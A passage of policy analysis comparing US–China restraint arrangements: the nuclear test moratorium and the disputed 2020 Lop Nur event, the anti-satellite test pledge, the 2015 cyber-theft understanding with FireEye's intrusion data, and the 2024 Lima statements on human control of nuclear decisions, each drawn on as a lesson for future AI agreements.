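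The public evidence is thin. The CTBTO confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events near Lop Nur that day, 12 seconds apart, but could not determine their cause. Its coordinates for them are nearly 60 km apart, although locations for such weak signals are uncertain. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that one signal had features consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern when only one good station records it. Rodgers and Bermudez examined images of the site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Their institute found no conclusive evidence, according to Tandon's *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (2026). PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government had confirmed the charge.

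Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, was much more confident. He said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake or a mining accident. American intelligence agencies may have unpublished evidence. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests, and urged all five nuclear-weapon states to renew their commitment to a moratorium.

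Under the treaty, a member could request an inspection to investigate such a dispute. If 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council agreed, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Reaching Critical Will lists nine whose ratification is missing: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. Russia joined the list in 2023 by revoking its ratification. The United States and China kept their restraint informal, which required no ratification but left them without the inspections that might have settled their dispute.

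Past visits show how much access can reveal. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a Chinese physicist who had visited an American weapons laboratory in 1978 later arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including Lop Nur. The visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels, and Washington later found this information useful. No regular arrangement for such visits exists today.

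### Matching a test that China denies

Yeaw said in February 2026 that the United States would return to testing and would base its standard on what China and Russia did. He ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere and left the timing to Trump. In August he was still arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026).

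This is tit-for-tat, but China denies having made the move that Washington wants to copy. If the accusation is right, China cheated more than five years before the United States publicly accused it, and that delay would weaken any threat of retaliation. If it is wrong, a US test would break the moratorium, and China could resume testing while claiming that it was only responding. China might gain more from new tests than the United States would, because it has much less data from old ones. That gives the United States a reason to keep the moratorium even if it believes that China broke it once, on a small scale.

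Both governments have taken limited steps to improve monitoring. In October 2025, the head of the CTBTO praised China for starting to certify two more seismic stations, according to Global Times (2025). On 1 May 2026, the United States joined Britain and France in proposing that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss ways to detect tests of any size. The United States also set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled test (Trevithick, 2026).

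The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) collects conflicting accounts of the diplomacy. American officials told The Wall Street Journal in September that they had been quietly talking to China about its arsenal and the alleged test, whose yield they put at 10 tons. CNN then reported that the administration had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites, and that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing any visits.

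Washington's public position has become more hostile to the test ban. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a resolution on the treaty in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. In October 2026 the American mission to the UN claimed that the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against nuclear testing. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention testing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the declaration gave no time frame. The United States has prepared for explosive testing and threatened to resume it, but has not announced a test.

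### The American pledge on satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft straight up into a satellite to destroy it. The fragments stay in orbit, sometimes for decades, and move fast enough to wreck anything they hit. The United States destroyed satellites this way in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007 and India in 2019. The Chinese test was the most harmful because it hit an old weather satellite more than 800 km up and left over 3,000 trackable pieces. Russia destroyed a satellite in November 2021, and the debris forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

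On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The pledge still allowed the United States to keep its interceptors, test them without hitting a satellite, and develop other weapons such as jammers, lasers and satellites that can attack other satellites. It had no expiry date and did not depend on what other countries did.

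Canada made the same promise in May, followed by New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France before the end of the year. By the end of 2023 more than thirty states had joined, including every member of the European Union. Most of them had no such missile to test. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding, American-backed resolution that called on all states to make the commitment. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained.

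Chinese diplomats said they welcomed real arms control in space but opposed attempts to use it to widen one country's military advantage. Russian diplomats objected that the resolution would let states continue to develop, build and even use these missiles, without requiring them to destroy the ones they had. Both governments instead wanted a treaty banning weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites, which they had proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. The United States rejected it because it contained no means of verification and would not stop a country from building or testing ground-based missiles.

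### Why Beijing did not reciprocate

The United States gave up little by making its pledge. It had already shown that a ship's missile-defence interceptor could hit a satellite, and it could keep practising against ballistic missiles. Americans also owned more than half of the world's working satellites, so they had the most to lose from debris. China was right to see self-interest in the offer. The small American concession may explain why China was unimpressed, but it does not explain why China refused, since China would also have given up little. No Chinese test is reported to have destroyed a satellite since 2007, and China has since tested interceptors without creating lasting debris.

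The narrow scope of the anti-satellite test pledge does not explain why China has not joined it. China accepted the nuclear test moratorium, which is also narrow because it leaves China free to build warheads and missiles. The space treaty that China and Russia proposed would also have allowed them to keep testing ground-launched anti-satellite missiles.

China's preference for a treaty explains more of its refusal to join the US moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests. China's nuclear test moratorium came with a treaty that its diplomats had helped write and that applied the same rule to everyone. In 2022, the United States announced a rule and then asked others to adopt it. By joining, China would have followed Washington's lead and weakened the case for its own proposal. It would also have received nothing in return, because the United States had already promised to stop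 testing regardless of what China did. A conditional pledge might have created a stronger incentive, but a US threat to resume testing would hardly have been credible, because the debris would have endangered American satellites too.

Military need may also matter. American forces rely heavily on satellites, so the ability to destroy them is more useful to China than to the United States. China has never publicly shown that it can hit a satellite in high orbit, and it may want to keep the option of a realistic test. By contrast, both countries had largely finished the nuclear tests they wanted by the time they signed the test-ban treaty.

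Ease of detection does not explain why China gave up nuclear tests but refused to join the ban on anti-satellite tests, because anti-satellite tests are much easier to detect. Other countries noticed China's 2007 anti-satellite test within days and can still track the fragments, while specialists cannot agree whether a nuclear explosion took place at Lop Nur in 2020. The United States and China gave up nuclear tests even though small ones are hard to detect, but this difficulty has since made their restraint harder to defend. Like a ban on small nuclear tests, a pause in training frontier AI models would probably be hard to verify, since a company can train a model inside a building without any visible sign of which model it is.

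Countries can join a moratorium without making identical sacrifices. China accepted the nuclear test moratorium after conducting less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States, apparently because it had been able to run its last series first. A moratorium with a later start date could give the country that is behind the same opportunity, but it would also give both countries a reason to rush. France, too, hurried through a final series of nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996 before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

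## The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither of their governments would hack companies for trade secrets to help other companies compete. They did so even though such theft is harder to notice than nuclear tests or satellite debris, which governments can look for from a distance. A hacker copies the files and leaves the originals in place. The United States published the promise in a fact sheet, and China published it in a separate list of outcomes. The promise is a useful precedent for AI because it concerned software and because private companies collected much of the evidence on whether China kept it.

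### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of cyber theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called such accusations irresponsible and unprofessional. Obama planned to press Xi on the subject at their first summit that June, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance weakened his position.

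On 19 May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The charges were the first brought against known state actors for hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. China pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues in protest, much as it later suspended arms-control talks over Taiwan.

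In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to freeze the property of foreign hackers, and by the end of August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September he called the alleged cyber theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", as the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records. Xi had already sent the Communist Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks. The administration held back the sanctions, and the two presidents announced their understanding on 25 September.

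### One sentence in two documents

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi Jinping's state visit stated that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft" of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. In English, item 48 of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) is the same sentence, except that it names China first.

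The two documents match less closely elsewhere. On peacekeeping and wildlife trafficking, the Americans wrote that the two sides "decided" to do things, while the Chinese wrote that they agreed to do them. The American fact sheet also gives priority to a system for notifying the other country of ballistic missile launches, which the Chinese list omits. But on cyber theft the Americans accepted both "agree" and "will", verbs that the State Department tells its negotiators to avoid in non-binding texts. Diplomats had evidently settled this sentence word for word. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* called the documents "parallel statements", which accurately describes how the governments published them but understates how closely they had coordinated them.

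Other versions of the promise differed more. A weaker but broader clause appears in a second White House fact sheet, on economic relations, and in item 11 of the Chinese list. At the joint news conference, Xi left out the condition about commercial purpose, at least in the interpreter's English. China Daily's bilingual *Outcome list* (2015) shows that the Chinese text of item 48 also differs slightly from the English.

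| Version | Strength | Conduct | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both English texts of the main promise | "will" not | Conducting or knowingly supporting cyber theft | Advantage for "companies or commercial sectors" |
| Chinese text of the main promise | *bude*, "must not" | The same | Advantage for "their" companies or sectors |
| Economic clause, in both governments' documents | "should not" | Conducting or knowingly supporting misappropriation by any means | Advantage for "their" companies or sectors |
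| Xi at the news conference | "will not" | Engaging in or knowingly supporting online theft | None stated |
| G20 communiqué, November 2015 | "should" not | Conducting or supporting theft by information technology | Advantage for "companies or commercial sectors" |

The most important difference is that Xi's spoken version omits the condition about the purpose of the theft. Taken literally, he promised not to steal a missile design from a defence contractor, but the written promise permits that theft if its purpose is military.

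Neither president admitted that his government had anything to stop. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama states that the United States does not spy for commercial gain, and Xi states that China opposes the theft of commercial secrets. Not having to confess made the promise easier for Xi to give. But without an admission, China would never announce that it had stopped, so Washington had to infer any change from the behaviour of hackers.

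The word "knowingly" left China some room to deny responsibility, because a government that buys stolen files from contractors can claim not to have known where they came from. According to Obama, Xi said he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, and Obama accepted this.

The two countries also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. The dialogue would review how quickly and how well each side answered requests for help with cybercrime, but it had no power to investigate whether either government had broken the promise about theft. Obama told reporters that the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and that he would still use sanctions if he needed to. In effect, he combined coordinated pledges with a reciprocal unilateral measure, since he was withholding a penalty he could impose if the theft continued.

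In November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, adopted the rule at their summit in Turkey. The G20 (2015) communiqué affirms that no country should conduct or support such theft. Obama said the United States had drafted the G20's cyberspace norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. China had now accepted the rule in a joint text, though with "should" instead of "will". Accepting it through the G20 was probably easier for Beijing, because a rule for everyone looks less like a concession to Washington. The joint text also gave other governments grounds to complain if China broke the rule.

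### What FireEye counted

The most detailed public evidence on compliance came from FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed the activity of 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, from early 2013 to mid-2016. The data came from breach investigations, networks that FireEye monitored for clients, and its security products.

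FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 at American organisations and 80 at organisations in 25 other countries and territories. More than 70 intrusions were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). An intrusion that lasted six months presumably appears in six of these monthly totals. The number of active groups fell too. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, whereas it had been tracking 60 to 70 groups in 2013.

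FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid an embarrassing discovery. FireEye therefore treated the understanding as one event in a longer change. American intelligence officials largely agreed, as Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*.

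The low figures for 2016 are the least reliable part of the study. The blog emptywheel pointed out that companies might later ask FireEye to investigate hacks that had begun months or years earlier, which would raise the counts. At the time, Mandiant's clients typically took about five months to discover an intruder. Late discovery may explain some of the apparent near-disappearance of Chinese hacking by May 2016, but not a decline that began two years before FireEye published.

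A more basic limitation is that FireEye counted intrusions of every kind, including those against governments, while the two presidents had promised only to stop theft for commercial advantage. Chinese hackers could have halved their intrusions by giving up military targets while still stealing trade secrets. They could also have kept the promise and still broken into American companies for military information.

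FireEye's list of later intrusions shows how hard it is to tell spying for commercial gain from spying for national security. In one case, hackers inside an American technology company gathered files on navigation software, which is useful for both missiles and commercial products. Three groups broke into four companies that worked on semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, but FireEye saw no theft of data. In none of the listed cases from after the promise were hackers confirmed to have taken business files out of a victim's network, though they often seemed to be preparing to take them.

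Other observers disagreed about whether China was complying. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the promise. Eight months later, Reuters reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. In a report that NDTV carried, a senior American official said only that the government was still assessing the matter and that a second round of talks with China had gone well.

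### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

Donald Trump's administration initially kept the understanding. In October 2017, after talks on law enforcement and cybersecurity, both governments said they would continue to carry it out. The following month, American prosecutors announced charges against three men connected with Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite-navigation equipment. Some of the alleged theft took place after September 2015. Private researchers had linked Boyusec to China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of directing the hackers.

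US accusations became more direct in 2018. In March the US Trade Representative cited continuing cyber theft as one reason for tariffs on Chinese goods. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the limits of the 2015 understanding. On 20 December the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of a group known as APT10, with stealing from dozens of technology companies in association with the Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the theft violated China's commitment. Britain made a similar accusation, citing the G20 communiqué and a promise Xi had made to the British government in October 2015.

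China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day that the United States had fabricated the facts. It denied that the Chinese government had ever taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, accused the United States of large-scale cyber theft and surveillance, and demanded that it withdraw the charges. Zhu and Zhang have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence against them.

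The Trump administration had a reason to press these accusations, because they helped justify its tariffs. But the indictment named individuals and described their methods in detail, and several other governments backed its main claim. China probably did break the promise, though how often is much less clear, because nobody has published a count for 2017 and 2018 comparable to FireEye's.

### Why the intrusions declined

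The 2015 promise cannot have started a decline that began in 2014. At most, it helped keep the numbers down. It did not show an intention to stop stealing, because a government that meant to continue could have made the same promise.

The threat of sanctions also came too late to start the decline, but it best explains why Xi agreed to the promise when he did. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited the threat along with several other causes. The earlier indictment fits the timing of the decline better. Prosecutors charged the five officers in May 2014, the month after FireEye counted more than 70 active intrusions, and activity began to fall that summer. American officials told The Washington Post in late 2015 that the Chinese army had cut back its commercial hacking because of the indictment. The five men were unlikely ever to face an American court, but the charges showed Beijing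 that Washington could identify individual hackers and was willing to name them.

Xi had his own reasons to control the hackers. His campaign against corruption, which began soon after he took power in late 2012, threatened officers who used state computers for private profit, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new party group on internet security. Both steps came early enough to contribute to the decline in intrusions, but his main military reorganisation came too late. He created the Strategic Support Force, which brought the army's cyber units together, on 31 December 2015, when the intrusions had been declining for more than a year.

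The remaining possibility is that Chinese hackers became harder to detect. FireEye looked for a coordinated change of tactics but did not find one. One group replaced an exposed tool with less detectable versions, another changed nothing, and a third stopped attacking American organisations but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. However, FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. According to the 2018 indictment, APT10 had been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems since at least 2014, and using that access to reach their clients. A client that watched only for outsiders could easily have missed an intruder who came in through its supplier.

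Most likely, American pressure and Xi's own reforms together reduced the volume of hacking from 2014, while some theft moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. The promise may have reinforced Xi's orders for a year or two. It would have lost much of its value to him once Trump began to impose tariffs, because China could no longer expect to avoid economic punishment by holding back.

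### Proving a breach

FireEye could see into corporate networks that neither government had the right to inspect. Weedon (2015), a FireEye manager, said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the company had 3,100 customers in 67 countries. FireEye could also publish findings that an intelligence agency might have kept secret to protect its sources. Its main finding, that hacking had declined, is more credible because the company sold protection against hackers and had little commercial reason to report a decline. But what it could see depended on who its customers were, and Beijing could dismiss FireEye as an American company that worked closely with Washington.

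FireEye's evidence was also incomplete. The company identified groups by their tools, their targets, the language settings in their software and the hours they worked, but it acknowledged that it never had conclusive proof and that hackers could plant false clues. Even a correct identification might show only that a hacker worked in China. The groups ranged from military units to contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree. To prove that China had broken its promise, an accuser also had to show that the government knew about the theft and meant to help companies.

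Purpose was the hardest of these to prove, but the United States had insisted on it. American agencies spy on foreign companies for security reasons. Documents that Snowden leaked described how the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American officials defended such operations on the grounds that the government did not pass what it learned to American companies. They were fairly consistent about this. The promise of September 2015 would not have forbidden Chinese hackers' theft of the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government, and the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, expressed some professional admiration for that theft.

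Many Chinese officials regarded this distinction as self-serving. In China, state-owned companies build both weapons and civilian aircraft, so a stolen engine design can serve both the air force and an airline manufacturer. If each government had promised only to oppose "cyber theft", each could have defined the term as it liked, and Washington could not have accused China of breaking a rule that Beijing had accepted. The shared sentence defined the rule, although it could not establish what a particular hacker had intended.

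A promise about AI would face similar problems of evidence. The companies that run the models hold most of the records of their failures, so any system for reporting AI incidents would also depend on those companies. The 2015 wording would also fit AI models badly. A trained model's weights are a trade secret but may also be a military asset, so a government that stole them for its armed forces could claim to have kept its promise.

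## Matching statements on nuclear weapons and AI, November 2024

In 2015 the two governments put one agreed sentence about cyber theft into two national documents. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, for the last time before Biden left office, each government similarly published an account in which the two leaders recognised a need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They had never made such a statement before. China had suspended arms-control talks that July, and in September it had declined to support much the same principle at a conference in Seoul.

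### The Western pledges of 2022

In June 2022 the British government promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The following month France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a more detailed promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a joint text for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the systems and analysts a leader relies on to learn whether an attack is under way.

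The three governments described the promise as consistent with long-standing policy, so none of them gave anything up by making it. They put it in a paper that China was unlikely to endorse. In that paper, they condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, called for a halt to the production of material for nuclear weapons, and urged other states to publish more about their nuclear plans. China is Russia's partner, is enlarging its nuclear arsenal, and publishes very little about it.

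In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar statement about human control, but neither did so at the time. Beijing preferred to promote its own pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese officials urged other powers that year to adopt the same pledge, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

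### The Geneva talks

Biden and Xi had agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and an official from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation. Asia Financial reported that the talks were not thought to have covered decisions on nuclear weapons.

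The delegations issued no joint text. Both governments called the talks constructive, but the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The United States and China cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in 2024. Both resolutions dealt only with civilian uses. The two governments had no technical dialogue on military AI that could have led to the nuclear statement.

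Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said little about how the United States and China reached the statement. When a reporter in Lima suggested that the two sides had negotiated it beforehand, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." In the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he also declines to explain why China had changed its mind since Seoul.

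### The Lima texts side by side

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both state a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Diplomats had almost certainly agreed on this central phrase in advance, since the wording is identical.

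China published three other versions. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried the readout in Chinese under the names of its reporters Han and Yang. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson added detail in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry posted about three and a half hours after the English readout. Xinhua also issued a two-sentence item in English, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

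| Version | Subject and verb | Does the nuclear sentence mention AI? | Does the text also cover military AI in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American readout | The two leaders "affirmed" the need | No | Yes |
| Chinese readout in English | The two presidents "stressed" the need | No | No |
| Chinese readout in Chinese | The two heads of state hold (认为) that humans "should" (应) keep control | Yes, in an earlier clause | No |
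| Spokesperson's overview in English | The two presidents "affirmed" the need | Yes, in a later clause on military AI | Yes, in that clause |
| Xinhua's item in English | Xi and Biden "stressed" the need | Yes, "instead of AI" | No |

Every version, including Beijing's, attributes the view to both leaders. This makes Lima a stronger case than a meeting after which only one government reports an agreement, because Washington does not have to prove that Xi accepted the principle.

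The Lima statements use weaker verbs than the "will" of the 2015 cyber understanding. The presidents affirmed or stressed a need, and the Chinese text uses only "should". Neither government made a promise in its own name about its own forces. The statements therefore express a shared opinion in parallel, and readers have to infer any pledge.

The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means little, since Chinese officials used both within a few hours. The lack of a sentence on military AI in Xi's official readout may matter more. In the American readout, Biden and Xi also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The spokesperson's overview has an equivalent, but Xi's readout does not, in either language. Xi's readout also omits a passage on dealing with the risks of AI systems and making them safer, which appears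 in the other two documents. A leader's readout generally carries more authority in China than a spokesperson's elaboration, so Beijing gave these broader points a lower status than the nuclear one.

The sentence on nuclear weapons in the American readout appears in a paragraph about AI, and Sullivan described it as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. But the sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and taken alone it would also rule out a mechanical trigger.

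### What "control" leaves open

Neither government defined "control". The Arms Control Association, an American research group, explains the usual distinction in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target until that person has selected and authorised it. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts on its own while that person supervises and can stop it. A government with an automatic launch system could therefore claim that a human was in control if an officer was able to stop the launch.

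The timing of the decision is also unclear. A leader might order in advance that missiles should launch automatically if an enemy destroyed the capital. A human would have made that decision, perhaps years earlier, but a machine would judge whether the conditions had been met. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if its leaders were dead, though duty officers apparently remained part of the process. The Lima statements do not specify whether a fully automatic version would be acceptable.

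Early warning is a more practical concern because militaries have good reasons to use AI there. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on as a real attack. The American, British and French pledge arguably requires a person to remain in a role like his, because his judgment was critical to informing any decision. Under the Lima wording, a government could replace that person with software as long as a leader still gave the final order.

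AI could also influence the leader's choice directly. Suppose a system combines radar and satellite data, reports a 95% chance of an attack, and recommends one of three prepared responses. The president has six minutes and approves the recommendation. A human has made the decision, but without time to examine the evidence. People under pressure often defer to automated advice, and the danger grows as they have less time to decide. The Pentagon believes China is working towards the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before they are hit. That would give Chinese leaders the same short deadline American and Russian leaders already face.

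### American and Chinese policy after Lima

A month after the meeting, the U.S. Congress gave the American commitment a basis in domestic law. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, it declared that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to Biden and Xi's agreement, but the section does not mention China or depend on what China does.

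The Lima statements concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas in section 1638 Congress protected the stage after the president has decided, when people have to act before a weapon can be launched. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, the areas that the Lima statements had left open.

The section is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. The Biden administration had adopted a similar policy in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, but a later president could have discarded that policy without Congress, whereas repealing the law would require Congress. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, is therefore too generous in describing it as the first American policy on AI in nuclear command.

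Sullivan admitted in Lima that Donald Trump's team had given no assurances about the agreement. The Trump administration has nonetheless kept the policy, at least in writing. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration promised in a May 2026 report for the next conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than the Lima statement because it includes "informing" those decisions. It may remain the administration's fullest public position for some time, since the Pentagon does not plan a new posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

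China has since used broader language. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it called for humans to bear ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control. The Arms Control Association, which tracks each nuclear state's wording, lists no Chinese statement since Lima that repeats the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

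Outsiders cannot check whether either military has followed the principle, because both keep their command-system software secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated that November, says it is unclear whether the two countries have taken any steps in line with the statement. The American record after Lima therefore consists of promises that Washington had largely made already.

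### Two rival texts on military AI

Before the Lima meeting, the United States and China had each tried to win other countries' support for a text of its own. The United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. It revised the text after consulting other governments and launched the final version that November with about thirty of them. More than fifty states eventually endorsed it.

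The declaration is a non-binding list of good practices. States that endorse it should, for example, have senior officials oversee the riskiest applications, test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Any state could join, but China did not. The February version also included the 2022 language on human control of nuclear decisions, but Washington left it out of the final version, which therefore contained no specific commitment on nuclear weapons.

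Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative deals mostly with civilian AI and every country's right to develop it. It opposes "exclusive groups" and technological barriers; the United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before Xi's announcement. It calls on countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but has no list of practices comparable to the American one. It also gives a central role in governing AI to the United Nations, where China can count on support from many developing countries.

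| | Political Declaration | Global AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | United States | China |
| Main subject | Military AI | Civilian AI, development and governance |
| What it asks of armed forces | Oversight, testing, training and the ability to shut systems down | A prudent and responsible attitude |
| How others take part | States endorse the text | States express support, with further work at the United Nations |

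The American readout from Lima contains the phrase "prudent and responsible", which Chinese diplomats had used about military AI since at least 2021. Issuing separate statements let Washington accept this wording in one sentence and get the nuclear principle in another without either government endorsing the other's text.

The two governments have behaved differently at larger summits, where other countries supply the text. Both endorsed a modest "call to action" at The Hague in February 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries supported a more specific Blueprint for Action. The United States endorsed it but China refused, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported. The blueprint repeated the 2022 language on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, so the principle China accepted in Lima was narrower than the one it had turned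 down in Seoul. This difference may explain China's apparent change of mind better than any shift in its nuclear policy.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China joined. Three months later, the Trump administration repeated the nuclear commitment as national policy, though it had not endorsed this wider multilateral text.

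### Was the statement worth having?

Sullivan's own remarks support the critics. He said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, which suggests that neither government had to cancel a plan. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* objects that states have accepted the principle of human control without agreeing how to apply or enforce it, and finds no talks under way on either. The statement may even mislead the public if people take "human control" to cover the AI that supplies a leader with information.

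Sullivan defended the outcome by saying that countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI had to "start somewhere". He thought the longer-term danger was that the two governments could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields. In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover (2024) called the outcome a "big victory" for Biden after months of Chinese resistance. The U.S. Institute of Peace counted it among the meeting's notable outcomes.

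The concession was small, but China may have given up more than the United States. China has fewer warheads, so it has more reason to fear that a first strike could kill its leaders and destroy most of its missiles. Automatic retaliation might therefore appeal to it, yet it has publicly accepted a principle that seems to exclude that option. But the Communist Party guards its control of the armed forces closely, and would probably have refused to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine anyway. If so, China's promise was not a costly signal in Andrew Kydd's sense, and Washington learned little from it.

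A promise that demands little of either government can still be useful, because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war by mistake. A public statement gives officials in both countries something to cite if a general or contractor later proposes more automation. The November 2024 statements also showed that the two governments could discuss nuclear weapons and AI while their formal arms-control talks were suspended.

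The claim that Lima set a precedent is harder to support two years later. Negotiators in 1973 and 2015 quickly built on earlier US–China texts, but Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of "control" or announced talks to write one. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed a much wider understanding on military AI in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

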